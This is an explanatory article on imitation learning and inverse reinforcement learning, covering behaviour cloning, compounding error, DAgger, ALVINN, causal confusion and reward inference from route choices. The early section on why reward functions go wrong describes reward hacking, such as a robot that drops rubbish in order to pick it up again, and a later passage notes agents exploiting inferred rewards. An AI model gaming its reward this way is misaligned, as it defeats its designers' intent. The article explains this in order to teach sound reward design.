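# Specifying what an agent should do by demonstration: imitation, meta-learning and inverse reinforcement learning

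## Demonstrations, policies and rewards: the basic ideas

Learning from demonstration teaches a machine a task by showing it how someone else does it. The learner, called an agent, may be a robot, a car's control software or a game-playing program. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations, usually with the action taken at each moment, and the demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour was recorded. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", which fits only where a method assumes that the demonstrator acts well. The agent should use the recordings to learn a policy, which is a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a reward function that gives states or actions a numerical score, and the agent learns by trial and error which behaviour gets the most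 total reward.

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), uses "imitation learning", "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as names for one framework. It uses "demonstration" only for recordings that include the actions, and calls a recording of states alone "observations". A wider sense of "demonstration" that covers both is more convenient, since people would ordinarily call a video of a person at a sink a demonstration even if nobody logged the person's hand movements.

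Operators programmed early industrial robots by leading an arm through a movement, which the controller then played back. By the 1980s researchers were developing more flexible versions under the name programming by demonstration. A replayed movement carries no information about its purpose. In a short 1998 conference paper, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the inverse problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it sensed, and a model of its environment. Arora and Doshi note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that Russell had models of human and animal behaviour in mind as well as machines. The first algorithms for the problem followed in 2000.

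### Why reward functions go wrong

A reward function has to capture everything the designer cares about, because an agent that maximises it will exploit whatever the designer left out. This is usually called reward hacking. *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of Stanford course notes, gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for each piece of rubbish it picks up. The designer expects the robot to search the area for more rubbish, but it can keep earning rewards for ever by throwing a piece back on the ground and picking it up again.

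A designer who spots the loophole can close it, but it is harder to correct the balance between different parts of a reward. Arora and Doshi consider a car merging onto a busy freeway. The car gets one point for an action that brings its speed closer to that of the neighbouring car and loses one for an action that moves the speeds further apart. This reward covers matching speeds but leaves out keeping a safe gap in front and behind. Each omission calls for another term, and each term needs a weight. The designer usually finds the weights by training the agent, watching what it does and trying again.

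Software can now do some of the work of designing rewards. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, describes a line of systems that began with Eureka in 2023. In these systems, a language model proposes many reward functions, an agent is trained on each, and the language model refines the most successful ones. On standard walking and object-handling tasks, the resulting rewards equal or beat those written by experts. Somebody still has to decide what counts as doing the task well, because the search needs some measure of which agent did best.

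Demonstrating a task can be easier than writing a reward function for it, because people can do many things that they cannot put into a formula. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks what a person is optimising when riding a bicycle. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argue that it is hard to specify exactly how a driver should trade off one aim against another. However, in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) caution that a poor or inconsistent demonstrator may produce a poor agent, and that reinforcement learning may work better where a good simulator makes trials cheap and safe.

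### The Markov decision process

Most work on the subject uses a mathematical setting called the Markov decision process. We can illustrate its parts with a household robot that sees a person carry one used mug from the table to the sink.

A state *s* describes the situation at one moment, including where the mug is, whether it is clean and how the robot's arm is bent. An action *a* is something the agent can do next, such as closing its gripper. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. They are probabilities because the same action can have different results, as when a wet mug sometimes slips. The reward function R(s, a) gives a number at each step. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action,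 so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the state.

The return is the discounted total of the rewards along a course of events:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

If γ = 0.9, ten points for a mug that reaches the sink five steps from now have a present value of 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, averaged over the randomness in the dynamics and the policy. A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, without the rewards. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the missing rewards as the distinguishing feature of imitation learning, in which the agent has to learn how to behave without being told the reward function.

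### Copying, inferring, and learning how to infer

Imitation learning means learning a policy from demonstrations, with or without first inferring a reward function. The most direct method is behaviour cloning, which treats the task as supervised learning. Each recorded state is an input, and the demonstrator's action is the correct output. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise the sum of L(π(s), a) over all recorded state-action pairs (s, a), where L measures the difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The method needs no reward function or model of the dynamics. It assumes that the actions are worth copying, that the agent can physically perform them, and that the agent will meet situations like the recorded ones. The last assumption can easily fail, because small errors can carry the agent into states the demonstrator never visited, where it makes larger errors, a problem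 called compounding error.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. A planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm then has to turn that reward function into a policy. IRL requires more assumptions than cloning. It needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on their reward function. The simplest is that the demonstrator always acts optimally. IRL usually needs the dynamics, or a way to estimate them. It also needs a form for the reward function, often a weighted sum of features chosen by the designer.

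The extra assumptions allow what is learned to transfer to new situations. Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward function still applies. A robot with a shorter arm than the person's cannot copy the person's reach, but given a reward function that assigns ten points to a mug in the sink, it can plan its own route.

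The argument holds only if the inferred reward function is right in the new setting, and demonstrations alone rarely guarantee that. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the term degeneracy for this problem, in which many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, since it makes every policy equally good. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding a constant b to the reward at every step of an endless task adds b/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. The ambiguity is harmful when reward functions that fit the demonstration make different behaviour optimal elsewhere.

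Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. Applied to demonstrations, it produces a procedure that takes a new demonstration and outputs a policy or a reward function. In one-shot imitation, the agent performs a new task after a single demonstration, while meta-IRL infers a new task's reward function from a few demonstrations. Both methods assume that the new task resembles the training tasks in relevant ways.

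*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns to infer rewards from behaviour by training on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. On simulated pick-and-place tasks, it received only gestures in which the arm reached toward the goal without picking anything up. Agents trained on the inferred rewards scored an average of 0.82 for closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for reinforcement learning with the true reward. Every imitation method in the comparison scored zero or less, since copying the gestures does not complete the task. Supervised reward inference failed mostly because of gaps in its training data. Where the labelled states did not cover a region that the agent might explore, the agent could sometimes exploit the inferred reward function as it could a careless hand-written one.

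### One mug, three readings

The robot in the kitchen has one recording, and at least three descriptions of the task fit it: "repeat this motion", "this mug goes to the sink" and "used dishes go to the sink". All three imply the same behaviour in the kitchen as recorded, but different behaviour if the kitchen changes slightly.

| Situation | "Repeat this motion" | "This mug goes to the sink" | "Used dishes go to the sink" |
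|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | Carries the mug to the sink | Carries the mug to the sink | Carries the mug to the sink |
| Used mug, moved along the table | Closes the gripper on air | Finds the mug and carries it | Finds the mug and carries it |
| Clean mug, in the old place | Carries the mug | Carries the mug | Leaves the mug |
| Mug missing, used plate on the table | Goes through the motion with an empty gripper | Leaves the plate | Carries the plate |

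More recordings from the same kitchen would not help the robot tell whether the person wants this mug in the sink or used dishes in general. Suppose the reward function is R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s), where φ₁ is 1 when this mug is in the sink and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ is the number of used dishes in the sink. If the mug is the only dish in the kitchen and stays dirty, φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every state. The reward is then (w₁ + w₂)φ₁, which depends only on the sum of the weights, so weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) assign the same return to everything the person could do. One recording of the person walking past the mug when it is clean would favour (0, 1), provided the person's behaviour reflects what they want.

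The true reward function is identifiable if the data could, in principle, single it out. Russell stated the problem in terms of behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", but the kitchen example covers only one.

Matching the demonstrations is easy to confuse with specifying the intended behaviour. A policy matches the demonstrations if it acts as the demonstrator did in the recorded situations. A specification determines which behaviour is intended, including in situations that never appeared in the data. Error on the training data measures matching, as does error on a few held-out recordings from the same kitchen. A robot following any of the three readings would pass both tests.

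Behaviour cloning still involves this choice, even though it leaves the goal unstated. What a cloned policy does with a clean mug depends on decisions that may have seemed like implementation details, such as which inputs it receives. If its only inputs are the angles of the arm's joints, it can only repeat the motion. If they include the mug's position relative to the gripper, it may learn to follow the mug along the table. If they leave out whether the mug is dirty, it cannot learn to distinguish used dishes from clean ones.

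People face the same ambiguity when they watch one another. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on imitation from a few examples, showed participants a short clip of moving objects and asked them to explain it, then showed three clips of the same behaviour and asked again. The clips were deliberately ambiguous. In the worked example, a blue box leaves a corner and a red circle takes its place, which might mean that the circle belongs there and the box was merely in the way.

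For any system that learns from demonstrations, it makes sense to ask what the demonstrations determined, what they left open, and how the system filled the gap, even if only with a default that nobody examined. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) identifies one such default. Many methods assume that a person cares little about a feature if their demonstrations are inconsistent on it, but the person may simply not have been paying attention to that feature. In the paper's method, the robot works out which features the demonstrations underspecify and requests new demonstrations that target them.

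Language can also specify what a person wants. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm delivered a coffee mug in a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. A curved path past the laptop might mean that the user wanted the arm to avoid the laptop, stay near the person, or both, or that the user liked curved paths. Each simulated user could want the arm near to or far from any of four things, could want the mug upright or tilted, and could be indifferent on any of these five points. Excluding total indifference, this gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 different preferences. A single reward model had to cover them all, taking an instruction as an extra input.

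Because the instruction might be as vague as "stay away", a language model compared the demonstrated path with the shortest one between the same endpoints to infer the reason for the detour. It then marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant, and training penalised the reward model if its output depended on the others. The method did up to 15% better than earlier ones that combine language with IRL, and used up to 4.7 times less data. The demonstration showed the path but not the reason for it, which came from the instruction and the language model's common sense about laptops and coffee. Because that common sense can be wrong, Hwang and colleagues used a penalty instead of deleting the numbers marked as irrelevant.

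## Copying a driver: compounding errors and wrong cues

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was an early system that learned to drive on real roads by behaviour cloning. Dean Pomerleau built it at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van with a camera and computers on board. Pomerleau argued in *ALVINN* that it would be too hard to collect real images of roads in enough variety, so he trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each paired with the correct steering direction, instead of having it copy a person. The network then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

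Artificial scenes took hours to generate, and a network trained on gentle simulated bends could fail on a sharp real one. In Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the network instead learned from a person at the wheel. Each camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, fed five intermediate units, which fed 30 output units, each representing one steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. The training target was a smooth hill of activation centred on the person's current steering direction. When the network drove, the van steered towards the centre of the hill that the network produced.

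A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of returning to it. Pomerleau warned in the first ALVINN paper that the network would need to see recoveries as well as accurate driving. Software created artificial recoveries by shifting each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, as if the van were up to 1.75 metres off course. It also adjusted the driver's steering direction to compensate for each shift. Each real image therefore gave 15 training examples, including the original.

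Training on a long straight stretch could also make the network forget how to take bends. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a store of 200 examples and replaced 15 at a time, choosing the ten that the network already predicted best and five at random. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the van could drive itself at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road where it had not trained.

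Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, tested how much each of these techniques contributed. A network trained only on the current camera image drove off the right side of the road, because its training had ended on a right turn. A second network, trained with the shifted images as well, followed the whole test stretch but drove on average 28.9 centimetres to the right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimetres. Adding the store of past examples reduced these figures to 2.7 and 14.8 centimetres.

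The human driver had demonstrated how to stay in the centre of the road, and Pomerleau used geometry to work out how the van should steer if it was a metre to the left. Steering back to the centre was a safe guess for lane keeping, since hardly anyone would want the van to stay off-centre, but the method depended on the programmer already knowing what a good recovery looks like.

### What the training loss leaves out

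For a policy π_θ with adjustable parameters θ (in ALVINN, the strengths of the network's connections) and N recorded pairs of states and actions, a standard form of the behaviour cloning loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

This is the log loss, which is zero if the policy gives every recorded action a probability of 1 and rises as those probabilities fall. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, researchers often use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. Theoretical work often uses the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one.

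All of these losses are averages over states that the demonstrator visited. Let d_π be the distribution of states that a policy π visits when it is in control, and let π* be the demonstrator's policy. Cloning minimises the expected loss over d_π*, but the copy's performance on the road depends on its loss over d_π. In most supervised learning the two distributions would be the same, because a program's mistake in labelling one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it gets next. When a driving program steers too far left, it changes the next image it receives.

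### How small errors add up

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. The copy picks a different action with average probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits. The bound then follows in three steps.

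1. Until its first mistake, the copy is in the same states as the demonstrator would be. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the copy's error rate on the demonstrator's states at that step.
2. After the first mistake, the copy may be somewhere that the demonstrator never went, and the training error gives no information about how it will behave. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, which comes to at most T.
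3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε₁ + Tε₂ + … + Tε_T. The error rates sum to Tε, so the total is T²ε.

The expected total cost J of a policy π over T steps satisfies J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε, where π* is the demonstrator's policy and ε is the rate at which π disagrees with it. If π agrees with the demonstrator 99% of the time (ε = 0.01) and T = 100, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 100. That is the most any policy could incur in 100 steps, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

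The bound describes a worst case, but a simple example comes fairly close to it. If a van has a 0.01 probability at each step of making a mistake that takes it off the road for good, its expected cost over 100 steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to 100, or about 37. The expected cost is 0.53 over 10 steps and 1.97 over 20, so doubling the length of a short drive nearly quadruples the cost.

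A learner does much better if its error rate is ε in the states it visits itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that its extra cost over T steps is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. The proof compares a run in which the learner hands over to the demonstrator after t steps with one in which it hands over a step later. The two runs differ in a single choice, which is wrong with probability εₜ and, when wrong, adds at most u to the total cost. Summing these differences over all T steps gives the bound.

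If u = 1, the van's expected extra cost over 100 steps falls to at most 1. However, u is small only where the van can recover from mistakes. On a mountain road with no barrier, one wrong turn of the wheel could make every remaining step a failure. In that case u is close to T, and the bound is quadratic again.

### DAgger: asking the demonstrator about the copy's mistakes

To get a low error rate in the states it reaches itself, the learner needs examples from those states. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) that collects them as follows.

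1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The learned policy takes control, and the system records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The demonstrator gives the action that they would have taken in each of those states.
4. The learner adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
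5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the learner keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

The demonstrator can also take control part of the time in the early rounds. The first policies make so many mistakes that they would otherwise spend much of their time in states later policies never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track where a kart can fall off at any point. A person steered with a joystick, and the learner predicted the joystick's position five times a second from a small copy of the game image. Its policy was only a weighted sum of the pixels' colour values. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 examples.

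Ordinary cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps. The laps were much alike, and none showed how to recover from the copy's mistakes. With an earlier interactive method, which mixes the policies from successive rounds at random, the copy still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds and did not fall off at all after 15.

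In a second experiment, with the game Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the recordings contained no jumps from right against one. The cloned policy sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there. DAgger collected examples from that position, and its policies learned to get unstuck.

In ALVINN, the programmer decided what the van should do away from the centre of the road. With DAgger, the demonstrator decides this instead, so the method also works when the programmer does not know the right action. However, someone has to label thousands of situations, and a half-trained policy has to take control to find them. Letting it take control is harmless in a game, but a van would need a safety driver.

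DAgger's guarantee also depends on which policies the learner can choose from. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies DAgger has trained makes errors in the states it visits at a rate close to that of the best single policy in the set on all the states collected. If no policy in the set can imitate the demonstrator well in those states, the error rate stays high however many rounds are run.

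### When the length of the task matters

The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given. In practice, ε depends on the number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more examples. Recent theory accounts for this, but its results at first seem to contradict one another. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, 2025) credit Foster and co-authors with showing in 2024 that cloning with the log loss can, in some settings, remove the effect of the task's length entirely.

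A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that the learner has a finite set of candidate policies, that the demonstrator's policy is one of them, and that the learner picks any candidate that agrees with every action in n demonstrations. Consider a bad candidate that would disagree with the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction η of all runs. It survives n demonstrations with probability (1 − η)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ηn). With M candidates, the probability that any such bad candidate survives is at most Me^(−ηn). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ gives

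η = ln(M/δ)/n

With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, η is about 0.018. So with 99% confidence, the copy would depart from the demonstrator's behaviour in at most 1.8% of runs. T does not appear in the formula, so the figure is the same for runs of ten or ten thousand steps. If a failed run has a fixed maximum cost, the expected extra cost does not depend on T either. If every step after a failure can cost 1, the extra cost grows in proportion to T, which is still slower than T².

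The older bound still holds here, but it is loose. It allows for a copy whose mistakes are spread across as many different runs as possible, and it keeps the error rate per step fixed as the task grows longer. In this case, a demonstration twice as long tests each candidate at twice as many steps, which lowers the error rate per step. This argument requires the number of candidates to stay the same. If a longer task requires a separate rule for each step, M grows exponentially with T, and the formula again depends on the task's length through ln(M).

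It also assumes that the copy can match the demonstrator's actions exactly. This is reasonable for chess moves. With a steering angle, the copy will nearly always be off by a fraction of a degree, so under the 0–1 loss it is wrong at nearly every step. The result then depends on whether the physical system corrects small deviations or magnifies them.

Simchowitz and colleagues studied exponentially stable systems, in which the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both without control and under the demonstrator's control. The demonstrator's policy is smooth and deterministic. Even so, they proved that for some families of these problems, any learner that produces a similarly simple policy will make larger errors in execution than the error achievable on the demonstrator's own states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

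In their proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own dynamics and demonstrator. Each demonstrator's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner has too little data to tell which system it is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate poorly. Any simple policy that imitates well makes at least one of the systems unstable, and small errors compound there. If a deviation grows by 10% at each step, one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

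In a simulation of such a system, a policy cloned with squared error drifted further and further from the demonstrator's path. Policies that generate actions with a diffusion model did better, especially when they committed to several actions at a time (action chunking). Sending the system no commands at all caused larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and it eventually beat every learned policy.

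The theorem applies to learned policies of a certain form, however they are learned, so it also covers inverse reinforcement learning that has only the recordings and no further contact with the environment. A learner that knows the dynamics or uses a more complicated kind of policy can avoid the theorem's limit, at least in principle. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. But if the system is unstable without control, no method that relies only on ordinary recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

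One way to make demonstrations cover more situations is to add random noise to the demonstrator's actions as they are carried out. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, and the demonstrator's next actions show how to respond. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that if the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances, this method can keep errors from growing exponentially without going back to the demonstrator after training. On a simulated humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than DAgger, which suffered when its early policies behaved badly and produced poor data. The noise serves the same purpose as ALVINN's shifted images, but it physically moves the system, and the demonstrator supplies the correction.

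The remaining assumption in the simplified case was that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. When it is not, the problem is called misspecified. In 2025 Dhruv Rohatgi and co-authors showed that a learner trained to predict one step at a time can then do worse than the best candidate by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the task's length.

Misspecification often arises because the demonstrator can see something that the copy cannot. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied demonstrators that are programs with full access to a simulator's internal state, while the copy sees only a few recent images. Their bound on the copy's loss adds up the copy's uncertainty about the true state at each step. If the copy can use its whole history perfectly and assigns an average probability of 0.999 to the most likely state, the bound allows a loss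 of up to 0.002 per step. Over 100 steps, that is up to 0.2 out of a maximum total reward of 1.

They also trained simulated walkers, including a dog and a humanoid, and found that copying such a demonstrator became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as they added random noise to the motors. The noise makes it harder for the copy to work out the state from its past observations. Copying sometimes worked better when the demonstrator had trained with extra noise, even though the copy would not face that extra noise.

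These results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions. A program that copies chess moves and has the same view of the board as the player may need no more games to imitate long matches than short ones. Steering a van is continuous, so the errors of a program that copies the driver depend on how the van responds to the wheel and on whether the recordings include corrections. If the driver also checks a mirror outside the camera's view, some error will remain at every step and will have more chances to matter on a longer drive.

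### Learning the wrong cue

ALVINN also shows a different way cloning can fail. Pomerleau trained a network on less than two miles of multi-lane highway with grass along the left side. The grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the camera image. The triangle grew as the van moved left, so its size was a good guide to how sharply to steer right. The network came to rely on it heavily and largely ignored the centre and bottom of the image.

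The network steered worse where a guardrail replaced the grass. Pomerleau tested it on 180 images, and its average steering error on the 32 that showed a guardrail was more than double its average on the full set. The network would have driven off the road if left in control on that stretch.

A standard remedy, adding random noise to every pixel during training, made the problem worse. It obscured the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass easy to see. Pomerleau then added patches of uniform brightness, mostly near the edges of the image, to imitate passing cars and guardrails. After training on these images, the network steered about as well past guardrails as elsewhere. As with the shifted images, the programmer had added knowledge missing from the driver's recordings, here that the roadside can change without changing how one ought to steer.

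The grass was part of the scenery, but a cue can be more deceptive when it comes from the driver's own actions. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this problem causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a camera inside a car records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A copy can learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and the driver was braking for a pedestrian ahead. Covering the dashboard would make the copy safer, so in this case more information leads to worse driving.

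A policy can match the driver on almost every image by relying on the light alone. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second for a minute, the driver brakes once for three seconds, and the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous image. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on will be wrong on only two of the 600 images, one when the driver starts braking and one when the driver releases the brake, so it is right 99.7% of the time. In control of a car, it would never brake, because the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on.

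De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine tested the effect in simple control tasks, including a simulated hopping robot, and in Atari games. They trained one copy on the usual observations and another on observations that also included the demonstrator's previous action, which in the Atari games was drawn on the screen as a number. The second copy predicted the demonstrator's actions at least as well as the first, but tended to perform worse when it was in control.

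Their solution first trains a single network to predict the action from many different subsets of the input features. Each subset defines a candidate policy, so ten features give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidates. The next step is to find out which features matter by letting candidates act, so that the dashboard light reflects the copy's decisions instead of the driver's. In one version of the method, the demonstrator then says what to do in situations where the candidates disagree. The other version measures each candidate's reward and favours the features that go with high rewards. It needs no further help from the demonstrator, but it needs a reward signal, which imitation was meant to make unnecessary.

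Jonathan Spencer and co-authors replied in 2021 that much of this is the old problem of distribution shift in a severe form. The copy's past actions become its inputs, so a small change in behaviour quickly produces inputs unlike those in training. On this view, the learner needs data from the right states more than it needs a causal model. They also found that plain cloning did very well on several standard benchmarks, and concluded that these were too easy to reveal the failures roboticists meet in practice.

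The reply is persuasive for the brake light. The policy that follows the light disagrees with the driver at least once in every recording that contains a stop. The argument from whole runs implies that one such recording would rule this policy out if some other candidate predicted the driver's action correctly for every image. But no candidate does, because a person's reaction time varies and the exact moment of braking is hard to predict. The two errors that would show the light to be a bad cue are therefore easy to miss among many ordinary ones.

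The reply works less well for the patch of grass. On the stretch where the network trained, the grass was as reliable a guide to the driver's behaviour as the lane markings. When the guardrail appears, the network will steer wrongly even if the van has not drifted and is perfectly positioned in its lane.

Larger datasets have not removed such shortcuts. In 2025 Youguang Xing and co-authors studied general-purpose robot policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot recordings from many laboratories. They attributed part of the policies' poor generalisation to the fact that the recordings vary little within each laboratory but differ greatly between laboratories. An irrelevant feature such as the camera's viewpoint can therefore reveal which task the robot should perform, and a policy can learn to depend on it.

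### What more recordings would fix

More demonstrations of the same kind help most when the copy receives the same observations as the demonstrator, can match the demonstrator's actions exactly, and the candidate policies include the right one. In the simplified case above, doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound on the fraction of runs that go wrong. More ordinary driving data would also help with the brake-light problem if it contained many more stops and training gave enough weight to the moments when braking begins.

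With continuous actions, adding recordings may reduce errors too slowly to be useful. Zhang and colleagues consider learners whose error on the demonstrator's states falls in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of demonstrations and α is at most 1. If deviations grow by 10% a step, they become about 13,800 times larger over 100 steps. Offsetting that growth would take about 13,800 times as many demonstrations even with α = 1, and about 190 million times as many with α = ½. A modest number of recordings with deliberate disturbances would be a better use of effort.

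Training on a stretch of highway with guardrails and no grass would have reduced ALVINN's reliance on the grass. More miles of the same grassy highway would not have helped, just as more laps by the same careful driver did not improve the kart's driving. If the driver relies on a mirror outside the camera's view, the van needs another camera.

Pomerleau also reported that at a fork in the road, ALVINN's network might favour two very different directions at once, one for each branch, and swing between them. Recordings of drivers taking both branches would show that either is acceptable, but not which to take on a given journey, because that depends on the destination, which the network did not receive as an input. Pomerleau planned to add a separate module with a map to choose the turns.

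## Inferring a reward from the routes drivers choose

A route planner has to choose a branch at each fork, which ALVINN's network could not do. The planner needs a map, a destination and a reward function that measures how much the driver minds delays, tolls and awkward turns. The map supplies the dynamics, since a given turn always leads to the same road, and the driver supplies the destination. Route choice suits inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) well because only the reward function is missing and many drivers' phones record the routes they take.

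Each state is a stretch of road, and each action is a turn onto the next stretch. Rewards are negative, so they act as penalties, which stop at the destination. Suppose a commuter can choose between a toll road, which takes 20 minutes and costs £4, and a free road, which takes 35 minutes. If the penalty is x per minute and y per pound, the total is 20x + 4y for the toll road and 35x for the free road. IRL has to work out x and y from the commuter's choices.

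### The rewards that fit a choice

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell started with a case in which the learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's entire policy, and assumes that this policy is optimal. Number the actions so that the demonstrator takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action 1, and let Pₐ be the same matrix for some other action *a*. If R lists the reward of each state, the values V of following the demonstrator's policy satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

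(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

For each state, the left-hand side is the future reward from the demonstrator's action minus the future reward from action *a*. As Parr points out, these are linear constraints on R, which explains the degeneracy. The zero reward satisfies them, and so does any positive multiple of a solution or the sum of two solutions.

If the commuter takes the toll road every day, then 20x + 4y ≤ 35x, so y ≤ 3.75x. Paying a pound therefore bothers the commuter no more than 3.75 minutes of delay would. The commuter might not care about money at all, or might care almost enough to switch roads.

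Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the demonstrator's actions better than the alternatives by the largest total margin. They capped the size of the rewards, because otherwise doubling every reward would double the margin, and they subtracted a penalty for large rewards so that most would be zero. Linear programming solves the resulting problem efficiently.

They called this a heuristic, and the commuter example shows why. The margin is 15x − 4y. If x and y must lie between 0 and 1, the margin is largest at x = 1 and y = 0, so the method infers that the commuter doesn't care about money. The penalty on large rewards also pushes y towards zero. The method reaches this conclusion, which nothing in the recordings supports, because it assumes that the chosen road was much better than the other. The commuter may have only slightly preferred it.

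### Matching the driver without finding the reward

A learner that only has to perform as well as the demonstrator may not need the right reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state *s* and w lists their weights. The expected return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where

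μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

They called μ(π) the policy's feature expectations. It is the average discounted total of each feature that the policy collects, and it does not depend on the weights.

Suppose that a group of commuters take the toll road on 70% of trips and the free road on 30%. On average they spend 24.5 minutes and £2.80, at a cost of 24.5x + 2.8y. A program with the same averages has the same expected cost whatever x and y are. If it matches the averages only approximately, its performance is approximately equal. Let w* be the true weights, with length at most 1, and let μ_E be the demonstrator's feature expectations. If the distance between μ(π) and μ_E is at most ε, then

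|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The learner can therefore perform almost as well as the demonstrator without knowing w*.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a policy by proposing one reward function after another.

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and calculate its feature expectations.
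2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, for which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, calculate the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, the designer can inspect the list of policies and pick one, or the program can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the averages close to the demonstrator's. Step 2 uses the margin only to find a reward function that the current policies do badly on, so wrong weights matter less than in Ng and Russell's method.

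In a simulated highway experiment, a researcher demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, and the algorithm reproduced all five recognisably. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, crashing into those in the way. The learned policy did the same and crashed about as often. The inferred reward gave collisions a slightly positive weight (0.0094), as if the driver had slightly preferred to crash. This error did little harm on the simulated highway, but it could matter if another planner used the same weights on a road where cars were easy to hit.

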